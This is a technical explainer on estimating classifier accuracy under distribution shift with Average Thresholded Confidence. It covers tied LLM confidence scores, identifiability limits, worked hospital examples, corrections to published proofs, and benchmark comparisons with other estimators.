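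The held-out examples should be a random sample of the data the network was trained for. Suppose hospital A's network is right on 95% of healthy lungs and 60% of lungs with pneumonia, and 5% of its patients have pneumonia. Its accuracy on a random sample is about 93%, so the threshold falls at roughly the 7th percentile of that sample's scores. On a sample with equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia cases, the accuracy would be 77.5%, and the threshold would fall at about the 22.5th percentile of that sample's scores. ATC would match the source accuracy in both cases, but the two thresholds need not give the same estimate for hospital B. Li and colleagues advise keeping the class proportions similar in the source and target where possible.

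Li and colleagues found that an ensemble of their own estimators became stable with about 60 labeled examples per class, or 600 images for ten classes. That is enough for a network with 90% accuracy but not for one with 99.5%, which would make only about three errors on 600 images.

### Coarse scores

Ties are much more common when the score has only a few distinct values, as often happens with large language models used as classifiers. Many commercial services return only text. The user can ask the model to state its confidence, but the answers tend to be the same few round numbers.

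Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured how few distinct values language models' stated confidence takes. They asked nine models yes-or-no questions from three datasets, leaving out two model-dataset pairs in which the replies were often malformed. In the other 25 pairs, the stated confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct values, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the answers shared the most common value. They studied how to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer and did not test ATC, but tied scores affect it directly.

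Suppose a model has a source accuracy of 90% and states its confidence as follows:

| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source answers | 58% | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| Share of target answers | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

A threshold of 0.80 gives an estimated source accuracy of 95%, a threshold of 0.90 gives 83%, and no threshold gives a value in between. On the target, the same two thresholds give 90% and 70%. Counting seven-twelfths of the answers with confidence 0.80 as correct would reproduce the true source accuracy of 90% and give an estimate of 82% on the target, but this assumes that the same fraction suits both datasets. In the extreme case, the model states the same confidence every time, as Sun and colleagues observed with GPT-5-nano. An ordinary threshold then gives 0% or 100%, and counting a fraction always gives the source accuracy, even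 if the true accuracy on the target is different.

Recalibration can't separate tied scores, because it maps equal scores to equal scores. Sun and colleagues tried asking for more digits, but scores with three decimals ranked the classes less well in all six combinations they tested. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, their measure of ranking quality fell from 0.936 to 0.580, slightly below the level of random scores.

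The probabilities that a model assigns to the words "yes" and "no" are a better source when the service provides them, but they were available for only two of the nine models. These probabilities should be stored without rounding. Between 65% and 94% of them implied a confidence above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals left only 24 to 91 distinct values. Brom describes a service that rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which would create more ties.

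Sun and colleagues also asked each model ten narrower questions per case and combined the answers with a regression. This gave a median of 228 distinct values, with only 3% of cases tied at the most common one. But this method takes ten times as many queries, needs labeled examples to fit the regression, and improved the ranking of the classes in only 4 of the 25 combinations. The regression can also change the predicted answer, so anyone who uses it with ATC must decide whether to estimate the accuracy of the original model or the combined one, and count the source errors for that model.

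The score must also measure confidence in the answer the model gave, not the probability of "yes". Otherwise, a confident "no" would have one of the lowest scores and ATC would count it as an error.

### Reasonable defaults

For two classes, maximum confidence without temperature scaling is a sensible choice because it is the simplest, and other scores based on the ordinary probabilities are unlikely to change the estimate.

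For three or more classes, we recommend negative entropy after temperature scaling. In the results of Garg and colleagues, its advantage over maximum confidence comes entirely from unseen subpopulations, where its average MAE after scaling is 11.7 points, compared with 14.8 for maximum confidence. In the other 15 comparisons, the averages are almost equal, at 4.0 and 3.9. We rarely know in advance that the target contains nothing unfamiliar, so the extra protection is worth having. Calculating ATC-MC as well takes almost no extra compute, and is a sensible precaution with hundreds of classes, given the unexplained result on ImageNet. Li and colleagues suggest treating a large disagreement between scores as a sign that the shift may be severe.

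The source sample should be a random subset set aside before training, large enough to contain at least fifty errors so that the threshold doesn't depend on a handful of examples. If the only available score has only a few distinct values, it is worth computing the estimate at the thresholds on either side of the source accuracy and reporting both results. When the two estimates are as far apart as 70% and 90%, labeling a small target sample will be more informative than ATC.

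## When the source threshold gives the right answer on target data

A good score and a large source sample settle the threshold for hospital A. Whether the same threshold suits hospital B depends on how ATC's two kinds of mistake change from one hospital to the other. For a whole distribution instead of a sample, the earlier formula for ATC's error becomes

$$P_{\text{target}}(s \ge t) - P_{\text{target}}(\text{right}) = P_{\text{target}}(s \ge t,\ \text{wrong}) - P_{\text{target}}(s < t,\ \text{right}) . \tag{3}$$

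The left-hand side is ATC's estimate minus the true accuracy. The equation holds for any score, threshold and shift, so ATC's estimate is exact if and only if the right-hand side is zero. Both kinds of mistake can become more common without making the estimate wrong, as long as they remain equally common. Suppose errors above the threshold and correct predictions below it each make up 5% of A's images and 12% of B's. ATC then misjudges 10% of A's images and 24% of B's, but its estimate of B's accuracy is still exact.

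### Balance within groups

Many shifts change how common different kinds of image are without changing the images of each kind. Hospital A might take 80% of its X-rays with patients standing and 20% with patients in bed, while hospital B takes half of each. If the network's scores and errors on each kind follow the same distribution at both hospitals, equation 3 becomes a weighted average,

$$\text{estimated} - \text{true accuracy} = \sum_g \pi_g\, b_g ,$$

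where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the target and $b_g$ is the group's imbalance, its rate of errors above the threshold minus its rate of correct predictions below it.

ATC makes this sum zero at hospital A, but the individual imbalances may not be zero. They could be −2 points for standing patients and +8 for patients in bed, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. If hospital B's patients are split evenly between the two groups, the sum there is +3, so ATC's estimate is three points too high. The estimate is exact for every mixture of the two groups only if each group's imbalance is zero.

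### Why no method is right under every shift

Equation 3 depends on the labels of B's images, which are unknown. Garg and colleagues ask what one would have to assume to do without them. In Proposition 1, they suppose that the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $p_t(x)$ are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. They show that even then, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if these distributions and the assumptions about the shift together determine a unique $p_t(y \mid x)$.

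One direction is easy to prove. If only one $p_t(y \mid x)$ is possible, we know how likely each prediction is to be right, and averaging these probabilities over the target inputs gives the accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose two candidates, $p$ and $p'$, remain in a problem with classes 0 and 1, and they differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $p$ makes class 1 more likely than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ makes it less likely. On every disputed input, this classifier is more likely to be wrong if $p$ is true than if $p'$ is. Its target accuracy therefore depends on which candidate is true, although the source data and the target inputs are the same either way. For example, suppose the disputed images make up 40% of the target, and $p$ gives each a 70% chance of showing pneumonia while $p'$ gives each a 40% chance. A classifier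 that calls all of them healthy is 12 points less accurate on the target if $p$ is true than if $p'$ is.

The proof chooses a classifier whose accuracy depends on the disputed labels, whereas hospital B has one particular network. Less information can be enough to estimate a single network's accuracy. In an extreme case, if the network calls every image healthy, its accuracy is the share of healthy patients, which B may know from other records without knowing which images show pneumonia. Proposition 1 rules out a method that works for every classifier under unrestricted shift, but not one that works for a particular kind of classifier.

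Garg and colleagues summarize the result as showing that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the optimal predictor. That is right if "predictor" means the full probabilities, but accuracy is harder to identify than the best choice of class. For example, pneumonia is the best prediction whether its probability is 70% or 90%, but that prediction is right 70% of the time in one case and 90% in the other.

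Corollary 1 follows because two different shifts can produce the same target inputs but different accuracies. A method that gives one answer for those inputs must be wrong about at least one of the shifts.

### One target, two accuracies

Example 1 in the paper illustrates the corollary with a single measurement $x$. It follows a normal distribution $\phi_1$ with mean $\mu_1$ in class 0 and a normal distribution $\phi_2$ with mean $\mu_2$ in class 1, both with variance 1. Class 0 makes up a share $\alpha$ of the source and a different share $\beta$ of the target, so the source inputs follow $\alpha\phi_1 + (1-\alpha)\phi_2$ and the target inputs follow $\beta\phi_1 + (1-\beta)\phi_2$.

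Label shift explains this target if the share of class 0 has changed from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Covariate shift explains it equally well if values of $x$ near $\mu_1$ have become more or less common while the probability of each label given $x$ has stayed the same. The unlabeled data alone aren't enough to tell which shift occurred.

Garg and colleagues claim that the classifier's error under covariate shift, $\mathcal{E}_1$, differs from its error under label shift, $\mathcal{E}_2$, for every classifier $f$. The last step of their derivation contains a sign error. The difference $\mathcal{E}_1 - \mathcal{E}_2$ has one term for mistakes on class 0 and one for mistakes on class 1. The first contains the factor

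$$p_t(x) - \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,p_s(x) = \frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha}\,\phi_2(x),$$

and the second contains

$$p_t(x) - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}\,p_s(x) = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\phi_1(x).$$

The paper prints $\alpha-\beta$ in the second factor too, which gives both terms the same sign and makes it impossible for them to cancel. With the correct sign, and after substituting $p_s(0 \mid x) = \alpha\phi_1/p_s$ and $p_s(1 \mid x) = (1-\alpha)\phi_2/p_s$, the difference is

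$$\mathcal{E}_1 - \mathcal{E}_2 = (\alpha-\beta)\left[\int_{f(x)=1} r(x)\,dx - \int_{f(x)=0} r(x)\,dx\right], \qquad r(x) = \frac{\phi_1(x)\,\phi_2(x)}{p_s(x)} .$$

The two errors are equal whenever the classifier's boundary divides the area under $r$ in half. When the source classes are equally common, $r$ is symmetric about the midpoint between the means, so a boundary at the midpoint divides the area in half. That boundary is also the best possible one for the source, so good training would produce it.

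The corollary still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the errors differ, and almost any other boundary gives one. The table uses means of −1 and 1, equal class proportions in the source, and $\beta = 0.9$ in the target. The ATC score is any quantity that increases with distance from the boundary.

| Boundary | True accuracy under label shift | True accuracy under covariate shift | ATC's estimate |
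|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 82.0% | 87.9% |

With the boundary at 0.5, ATC's estimate is 3 points too low if the shift is a label shift and 6 points too high if it is a covariate shift. More data would not reduce either error, since the calculation already uses the exact distributions.

### Assumptions that do determine the accuracy

The problem often has a solution if we know which kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift with no new kinds of input, importance re-weighting with weights $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ recovers the accuracy. Under label shift, the weights are $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. We can find these weights without target labels if the input distributions of the classes are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Only one set of class proportions then reproduces the target input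 distribution.

Later work covers shifts that are neither purely one nor the other. In *sparse joint shift*, the labels and a few of the features change together, while the remaining features keep their distribution given the labels and the changed features. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that the target distribution is then identifiable if the remaining features differ enough between combinations of labels and changed features. The condition is again linear independence. If all the features can change, the shift is completely general and the result no longer applies. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves identifiability for shifts in which the class proportions change along with an unknown function of the input. Its conditions include linearly independent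 classes and the presence of every class in the target.

The same obstacle arises in a related task, producing a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), without target labels these sets can be both reliable for every class and small enough to be useful only under a restriction on the target's $p(y \mid x)$.

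These results concern what the data determine in principle. ATC does not estimate any of the weights or proportions involved, so its accuracy estimate may be wrong even when the true accuracy is identifiable.

### A model in which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC succeeds in one simple setting, taken from earlier work by Nagarajan and colleagues. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and two features. The *invariant feature* $x_{\text{inv}}$ determines the class. It is uniform on $[\gamma, c]$ for class 1 and on $[-c, -\gamma]$ for class −1, where $0 < \gamma < c$. The *spurious feature* $x_{\text{sp}}$ is 1 or −1 and tends to match the class. On an X-ray, the invariant feature might be the shadow of the disease, and the spurious feature might be a mark printed by the scanner in the ward with the sickest patients.

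The spurious feature matches the class with probability $p_{\text{sp}} > 1/2$ in the source and can match it with any probability in the target. Examples where it matches form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. Only the relative size of the two groups changes between source and target.

The classifier computes $w_{\text{inv}}x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}x_{\text{sp}}$ and predicts class 1 if the result is positive. Its confidence increases with the result's distance from zero. It would never be wrong if it ignored the spurious feature, but Nagarajan and colleagues showed that training on a limited sample, or for a limited time, usually gives that feature some weight.

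Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.3, and $x_{\text{inv}}$ is uniform on $[0.1, 1]$ for class 1. Class −1 is a mirror image, so we only need to consider class 1. In the majority group, the classifier computes $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.3$, which is at least 0.4, so it is always right. In the minority group, it computes $x_{\text{inv}} - 0.3$, which is negative when $x_{\text{inv}}$ is below 0.3. It therefore misclassifies the points with $x_{\text{inv}}$ between 0.1 and 0.3, which are 22.2% of the minority group.

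ATC must put as many source examples below the threshold as there are source errors. The lowest scores belong to minority examples with $x_{\text{inv}}$ near 0.3, where the classifier's output is close to zero. A threshold of 0.1 on the output's distance from zero, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.525, puts the minority examples with $x_{\text{inv}}$ in $[0.2, 0.4]$ below it. This interval is as long as the interval of errors, and no majority example scores that low, so the two counts match.

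The examples in $[0.1, 0.2]$ are errors above the threshold, those in $[0.3, 0.4]$ are correct predictions below it, and each makes up 11.1% of the minority. The majority has no mistakes of either kind. Both groups are balanced, so ATC is exact however the target mixes them:

| Minority share | True accuracy | ATC | AC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (source) | 97.8% | 97.8% | 68.5% | 97.8% |
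| 50% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 63.5% | 92.8% |
| 100% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 57.2% | 86.5% |

AC fails here because the classifier's confidences are far too low, a problem that doesn't affect ATC. DoC corrects for this on the source data, but from source to target, mean confidence falls only about half as much as accuracy. In a simulation of this model, Garg and colleagues found that AC, DoC and GDE all failed. Importance re-weighting recovered the true accuracy when they divided the confidences into more than five bins of equal width, but not when they used 100 equally filled bins.

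The general proof works the same way. If the classifier gives positive weight to both features, it makes no errors in the majority, and every majority example scores higher than every misclassified minority example. As the threshold rises from zero, the number of examples below it reaches the number of errors before the threshold reaches any majority score. The examples below the threshold are therefore all in the minority, and there are as many of them as there are errors, so the minority is balanced.

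The uniform distribution only makes the arithmetic easy. The argument requires one group with no mistakes of either kind. If there are two groups, the source equation then implies that the other must be balanced. In the earlier example of standing and bedridden patients, both groups had mistakes, so the source equation could hold without either being balanced.

### The finite-sample bound

With real data, the threshold comes from a sample of $n$ source examples. Theorem 3 states that, for a classifier that gives the spurious feature positive weight, ATC's estimate differs from the true target accuracy by at most

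$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n\,(1-p_{\text{sp}})}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $n$ is at least $2\log(4/\delta)/(1-p_{\text{sp}})^2$. If the spurious feature has negative weight, the errors are in the majority group instead, and $p_{\text{sp}}$ replaces $1-p_{\text{sp}}$ in the bound.

For $n = 10{,}000$, $p_{\text{sp}} = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 7.1 points, compared with 3.0 points from the earlier guarantee for the source. It is looser because only minority examples determine the threshold, and the source sample contains only about 1,000 of them.

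The printed proof is missing a factor of two. It bounds the sampling error in two quantities, the minority's error rate and its share of low scores, but includes only one of the bounds when it should add them. Adding both gives a bound of 14.2 points for a target that consists entirely of minority examples. The printed bound of 7.1 points is still correct if the minority makes up at most half of the target, because the majority contributes no discrepancy.

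Both figures are worst cases. In the worked example, the threshold puts 22.2% of the minority on the wrong side, so with 1,000 minority examples, the standard deviation of ATC's error on an all-minority target is only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Changing the groups themselves

The theorem allows the sizes of the groups to change, but not the distribution within each group. The table shows what happens when the range of $x_{\text{inv}}$ changes in the target while the classifier and its threshold stay the same. It covers only the minority because the classifier still makes no mistakes on the majority in any of these cases.

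| Range of $x_{\text{inv}}$ in the target | True minority error | ATC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 (as in the source) | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 to 0.35 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 12.5% | 25% |

In the third row, the target has lost half of the interval $[0.3, 0.4]$, which contained the correct predictions below the threshold, but kept all of $[0.1, 0.2]$, which contained the errors above it. Errors above the threshold now make up 40% of the minority and correct predictions below it only 20%, so ATC underestimates the error by 20 points. In the fourth row, the errors above the threshold have disappeared instead, and ATC overestimates the error.

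In the second row, lowering the upper end of the range from 1 to 0.5 removes only correct predictions above the threshold. The classifier's error more than doubles, but the two kinds of mistake remain equal, so ATC still predicts the accuracy exactly. In this example, ATC becomes biased only when the upper end falls below 0.4. Garg and colleagues' statement that shrinking the upper end leads ATC to overestimate accuracy therefore doesn't always hold.

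A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't in itself make ATC fail. A smaller change can make its estimate less accurate than a large one does if it affects one kind of mistake and not the other.

### Covariate shift is not enough

Every row in the last table describes a covariate shift. The sign of $x_{\text{inv}}$ determines the class in both source and target, and every target input also occurs in the source. Someone who knew the input distributions could calculate the target accuracy by re-weighting the source data, but ATC's estimate is wrong in two of the four rows.

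ATC can fail under covariate shift even when the confidences are perfect probabilities, not only when the classifier relies on a misleading feature and is badly calibrated, as this one does. Suppose that for every input, a two-class network's confidence is the true probability that its prediction is right. On the source, the confidence is uniform between 0.5 and 1, so the accuracy is 75%. ATC therefore sets the threshold at 0.625, so that a quarter of the scores fall below it.

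On the target, harder images are more common and the confidence is uniform between 0.5 and 0.75. Since the probabilities are still correct, the true accuracy is the mean confidence, 62.5%, and AC is exact. Half of the scores are above the threshold of 0.625, so ATC gives 50%. In equation 3, errors above the threshold make up 15.6% of the target and correct predictions below it make up 28.1%, while on the source both were 14.1%.

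The size of ATC's error depends on how far the confidences fall:

| Confidence on the target | True accuracy and AC | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (as in the source) | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 57.5% | 16.7% |

The difference is barely noticeable for a mild shift, but for the most severe one, ATC's estimate is far below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The estimates are too low because the target is harder than the source. On an easier target, with confidences between 0.75 and 1, ATC would estimate 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is 87.5%.

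We can see why correct probabilities don't help by grouping inputs with the same confidence $a$. A group's imbalance is $1-a$, its error rate, if it is above the threshold, and $-a$ if it is below. The imbalance is zero for every group only if all predictions above the threshold are right and all those below it are wrong. Otherwise, the estimate will be biased under some covariate shifts.

An unchanged $p(y \mid x)$ is neither sufficient nor necessary for ATC to give the right answer. The example shows that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because ATC was exact in Example 1, with the boundary at the midpoint, under label shift, which changes $p(y \mid x)$. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), however, write in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that both AC and ATC require $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same.

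Zang and colleagues also explain that ATC relies on a stable relationship between scores and errors. This is more accurate, but a stable relationship does not guarantee a correct estimate. In the calibrated example, a prediction's score equals its probability of being right in both source and target. Only the frequencies of the scores change, and that alone moves ATC's estimate 12.5 points away from the true accuracy.

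### How AC's condition compares

AC predicts target accuracy correctly if the classifier is calibrated on the target, however its scores are distributed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which deals with monitoring safety classifiers, proves that the same holds separately for each predicted class.

But calibration on the target is a strong assumption, even under covariate shift. The example above assumed that the predicted probability was correct for each input, whereas ordinary calibration requires this only on average over inputs with the same confidence. Suppose the network gives two kinds of image a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 90% of one kind and 70% of the other. If hospital A has equal numbers of both, the network is calibrated there. If hospital B has only the second kind, its accuracy there is 70% at the same confidence, although $p(y \mid x)$ is the same at both hospitals.

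*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that calibration on the source frequently fails to carry over to the target, and derives a necessary and sufficient condition for it to carry over under covariate shift. For confidence in the predicted class, the condition is that the average accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, even if the mix of images within that level changes.

AC and ATC can therefore each be exact where the other fails, AC in the calibrated example and ATC in the spurious-feature model. We can't tell from these examples which method will do better on real images, where both conditions hold only roughly.

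### Is there a more general theorem?

In the main text of the ATC paper, Garg and colleagues promise a more general condition that guarantees consistent estimates, meaning estimates that approach the true accuracy as the samples grow. They do not prove one in the appendix, but write that they "believe" ATC will be consistent if the relative distribution of inputs does not change among the errors above the threshold and the correct predictions below it.

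If the statement means that the inputs within each of these two sets keep their distribution, it is too weak, because the sets could still change in size by different amounts. If it means that the sets remain equal in size, it is true but only repeats equation 3. Garg and colleagues then restate it in the second way. Nobody can check that condition without target labels, or tell from it which real shifts satisfy it. In their conclusion, Garg and colleagues leave a broader set of conditions to future work. Four years later, Li and colleagues still describe ATC as a heuristic.

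Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, considers three tasks on unlabeled target data with two classes: calibrating the classifier, estimating the class proportions (quantification), and predicting the classifier's accuracy. He proves that a perfect method for any one of these tasks could be used to solve the other two.

For example, suppose the network predicts pneumonia for 300 of hospital B's images and no pneumonia for the other 700. A perfect accuracy estimator, applied to each set separately, gives 80% for the first and 95% for the second. The first set then contains 240 cases of pneumonia and the second contains 35 that the network missed, so 27.5% of the images show pneumonia. Conversely, if the network is perfectly calibrated on each set, its mean confidence on that set equals its accuracy, so AC gives the right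 estimate.

The equivalence requires a method that is perfect on every subset of the target, not only on the target as a whole. This is a very strong requirement because, if every image has a different score, Moreo's route from class proportions to calibration requires the proportion of pneumonia in sets of one image, which is the same as knowing each image's label. The equivalence is useful for turning methods for one task into methods for another, but it doesn't show that ATC or any other practical method is accurate. Moreo also writes that ATC can deal with both covariate and label shift. That reasonably describes where people use it, but the calibrated example shows that ATC isn't guaranteed to handle these shifts.

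Zang and colleagues prove a simpler result, that a network's error rate is at least as large as its *pseudo-label shift*, the distance between the class proportions it predicts and the true ones. With two classes, this distance is the difference between the predicted and true shares of either class. If the network predicts pneumonia for 30% of the images and only 10% show it, at least 20% of the predictions must be wrong. ATC can violate this limit because it estimates an error of zero whenever all the target scores are above the threshold, whatever proportions the network predicts.

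## Measured gains over averaging confidence

Garg and colleagues tested AC and ATC on real networks, comparing both with DoC, GDE and importance re-weighting on several hundred target sets.

### The 2022 experiments

Most of the target sets are artificially corrupted versions of test sets. Garg and colleagues used 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, each at five strengths, which gives 95 versions of each test set. The test sets came from CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes), CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, for a total of 380 target sets.

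The natural shifts are far fewer. CIFAR-10 has one newly collected test set. ImageNet has three, plus a set of hand-drawn sketches, and the 200-class subset adds artistic renditions. A network trained on MNIST digits faces three other digit collections. Four more tasks come from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice:

- FMoW contains satellite images. The source covers 2002 to 2012, and the targets are two later periods, each taken as a whole and split into five regions.
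- RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells, and the network must identify the genetic treatment that the cells received. The shift comes from differences between experimental batches.
- Amazon contains product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews, and the network predicts the star rating.
- CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic, in 18 subsets that depend on which demographic groups a comment mentions.

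Garg and colleagues trained DenseNet121 and ResNet networks for images, fine-tuned DistilBERT for text, and trained a small four-layer network for digits. They trained each network with four random seeds and averaged the errors. For each network, they fitted one temperature on the same held-out source examples used to set ATC's threshold, and applied it to every method. The temperature doesn't change GDE's estimates, because GDE uses only the predicted classes.

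The table gives the MAE in percentage points after temperature scaling. The classifier is DenseNet121 for all the image datasets except the digits. The last column is AC's error divided by ATC-NE's.

| Target data | Sets | AC | DoC | GDE | ATC-MC | ATC-NE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 1 | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 3.02 | 2.85 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 95 | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 | 3.1 |
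| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 95 | 13.10 | 10.14 | 9.85 | 4.75 | 4.94 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, natural | 5 | 8.61 | 7.81 | 5.13 | 2.04 | 1.45 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, corruptions | 95 | 13.35 | 12.38 | 5.41 | 3.09 | 2.68 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, natural | 4 | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 95 | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 | 1.7 |
| FMoW | 12 | 12.84 | 4.45 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 4.7 |
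| RxRx1 | 3 | 4.84 | 5.98 | 6.03 | 4.56 | 4.47 | 1.1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.5 |
| CivilComments | 18 | 11.03 | 10.99 | 16.65 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 1.5 |
| Digits, trained on MNIST | 3 | 14.81 | 14.56 | 24.42 | 2.40 | 3.50 | 4.2 |

Both versions of ATC have lower error than AC, DoC and GDE in every row. They also have the lowest errors on the BREEDS target sets, where every method's errors are much larger when the subpopulations are new.

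### What "2–4×" refers to

According to the paper's abstract, ATC estimates target performance "2–4×" more accurately than prior methods, and in the introduction this becomes "at least" 2–4×. Garg and colleagues name a baseline for the comparison only in the results section. There they report that ATC improves on GDE, which they call the next best alternative, by more than twofold on CIFAR and three- to fourfold on ImageNet.

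Their own table doesn't support those figures. Dividing GDE's error by ATC-NE's gives 1.7, 1.7 and 2.0 for the three CIFAR rows, and 3.5, 2.0, 7.8 and 1.3 for the four ImageNet rows. Only one of the ImageNet ratios is between three and four. GDE is also the strongest competitor in only half of the twelve rows. ATC-NE's median improvement over the best other method in each row, including importance re-weighting, is 1.7-fold.

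The median improvement over averaging confidence (AC) is 2.9-fold, so "2–4×" is a fair summary of the typical gain. But the ratios vary widely. Only three of the twelve are between two and four, while five are higher and four are lower.

For FMoW, a ratio of 2.3 is a better guide than 4.7. AC's error of 12.84 points on this dataset has a standard deviation of 12.06 over the four training runs, far larger than any other method's. Three errors of about 6 points and one of about 34 would produce this mean and spread. AC's average error on FMoW before temperature scaling was 33.5 points, so the scaling probably failed for one of the four networks. With ResNet50, where the runs agree closely, AC's error is 5.03 points and ATC-NE's is 2.22, a ratio of 2.3.

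AC's reported error on the CIFAR-10 corruptions is also doubtful. It is 16.50 before scaling and 11.91 after for both DenseNet and ResNet. Two different kinds of network are unlikely to have identical errors to the last digit twice, so one pair of figures is probably a copy of the other.

The ratio is low on the ImageNet corruptions because ATC-NE does unusually badly there. ATC-MC's error is 2.53, and AC's is 3.4 times as large.

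On RxRx1, ATC-NE is only 0.37 points better than AC. Only two of the three target sets have a real shift, since the third is ordinary test data from the source distribution. With ResNet50, ATC-NE is slightly worse than AC (5.63 against 5.21) and ATC-MC is about the same as AC (5.20), although ATC does better on all datasets according to the caption of the ResNet results.

On Amazon, AC's error is 1.5 times ATC's, but the difference is only 0.8 points because AC was already within 2.4 points of the true accuracy. Few decisions would depend on it.

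### How much of the gain comes from calibration

Temperature scaling reduced AC's error in every row, sometimes by more than the subsequent switch to ATC did. On ImageNet's natural shifts, scaling reduced AC's error from 18.13 points to 6.02, and switching to ATC-NE lowered the error to 0.80. On Amazon, scaling reduced AC's error from 8.01 to 2.38, and switching to ATC-NE lowered it to 1.59. A team that already monitors its network's raw mean confidence can therefore estimate accuracy much better by fitting one temperature on source data.

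Scaling helps less on the corruptions. For the 200-class version of ImageNet, it cut AC's error from 32.44 to 13.35, still five times ATC-NE's. Garg and colleagues point out that ATC does better without scaling than the other methods do with it. This is true in almost every case, but on these same corruptions unscaled ATC-MC had an error of 5.93, compared with 5.41 for GDE.

ATC's estimate on the source always equals the source accuracy, while AC's may be a few points off even after temperature scaling. This advantage is separate from thresholding. DoC also matches the source accuracy but still averages the confidences, so comparing it with AC isolates the effect of that match. After scaling, DoC's error was within one point of AC's in nine of the twelve rows. Matching the source accuracy therefore explains little of ATC's lead, and most of it must come from counting the examples above a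 threshold instead of averaging.

### The 2023 re-run

Lu and colleagues repeated most of these comparisons with their own networks while testing new estimators based on optimal transport. They used ResNet18 for CIFAR, ResNet50 for the other image datasets and DistilBERT for text, with three random seeds and temperature scaling throughout. They left out FMoW and the digit datasets and added Camelyon17, a two-class task on tissue images from different hospitals.

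| Target data | AC | ATC-MC | ATC-NE | AC ÷ ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 5.97 | 3.38 | 3.15 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.10 | 4.20 | 3.37 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.83 | 6.80 | 6.63 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural | 8.50 | 3.57 | 2.60 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.34 | 1.59 | 3.41 | 3.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 1.2 |
| RxRx1 | 5.21 | 6.53 | 6.86 | 0.8 |
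| Amazon | 2.62 | 1.63 | 1.54 | 1.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.54 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.7 |

The gains are again large on corrupted images and on ImageNet's natural shifts. ATC-MC also beats ATC-NE on the ImageNet corruptions, as it did in the 2022 results, so that oddity doesn't depend on one set of networks. The gain is much smaller on Camelyon17, the task most like our hospital example, and GDE beat both methods there with an error of 5.19.

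For ImageNet, Lu and colleagues set aside 50,000 training images to fit the temperature and the threshold, but they started from publicly available weights already trained on ImageNet. Those weights had most likely been fitted to the same images, so the source accuracy may be too high. ATC's errors were small anyway, but the exact figures are less reliable than those of Garg and colleagues, who used ImageNet's separate validation set.

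The published table also seems to contain a copying error. The rows for unseen subpopulations in ENTITY-13 and LIVING-17 match in seven of their eight columns, although the standard deviations all differ.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the gains hold when class proportions change. They drew new proportions at random around the original ones and resampled the target images to match. With ten classes, a class that made up 10% of the images would typically end up with between 6% and 14%. The results hardly changed. The errors of AC and ATC-NE were 8.67 and 3.13 on the CIFAR-10 corruptions, and 8.36 and 2.47 on ImageNet's natural shifts. The same procedure produces much more uneven proportions with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the ImageNet result is stronger evidence than Lu and colleagues' description of the shift as "mild" suggests.

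### Two datasets where averaging won

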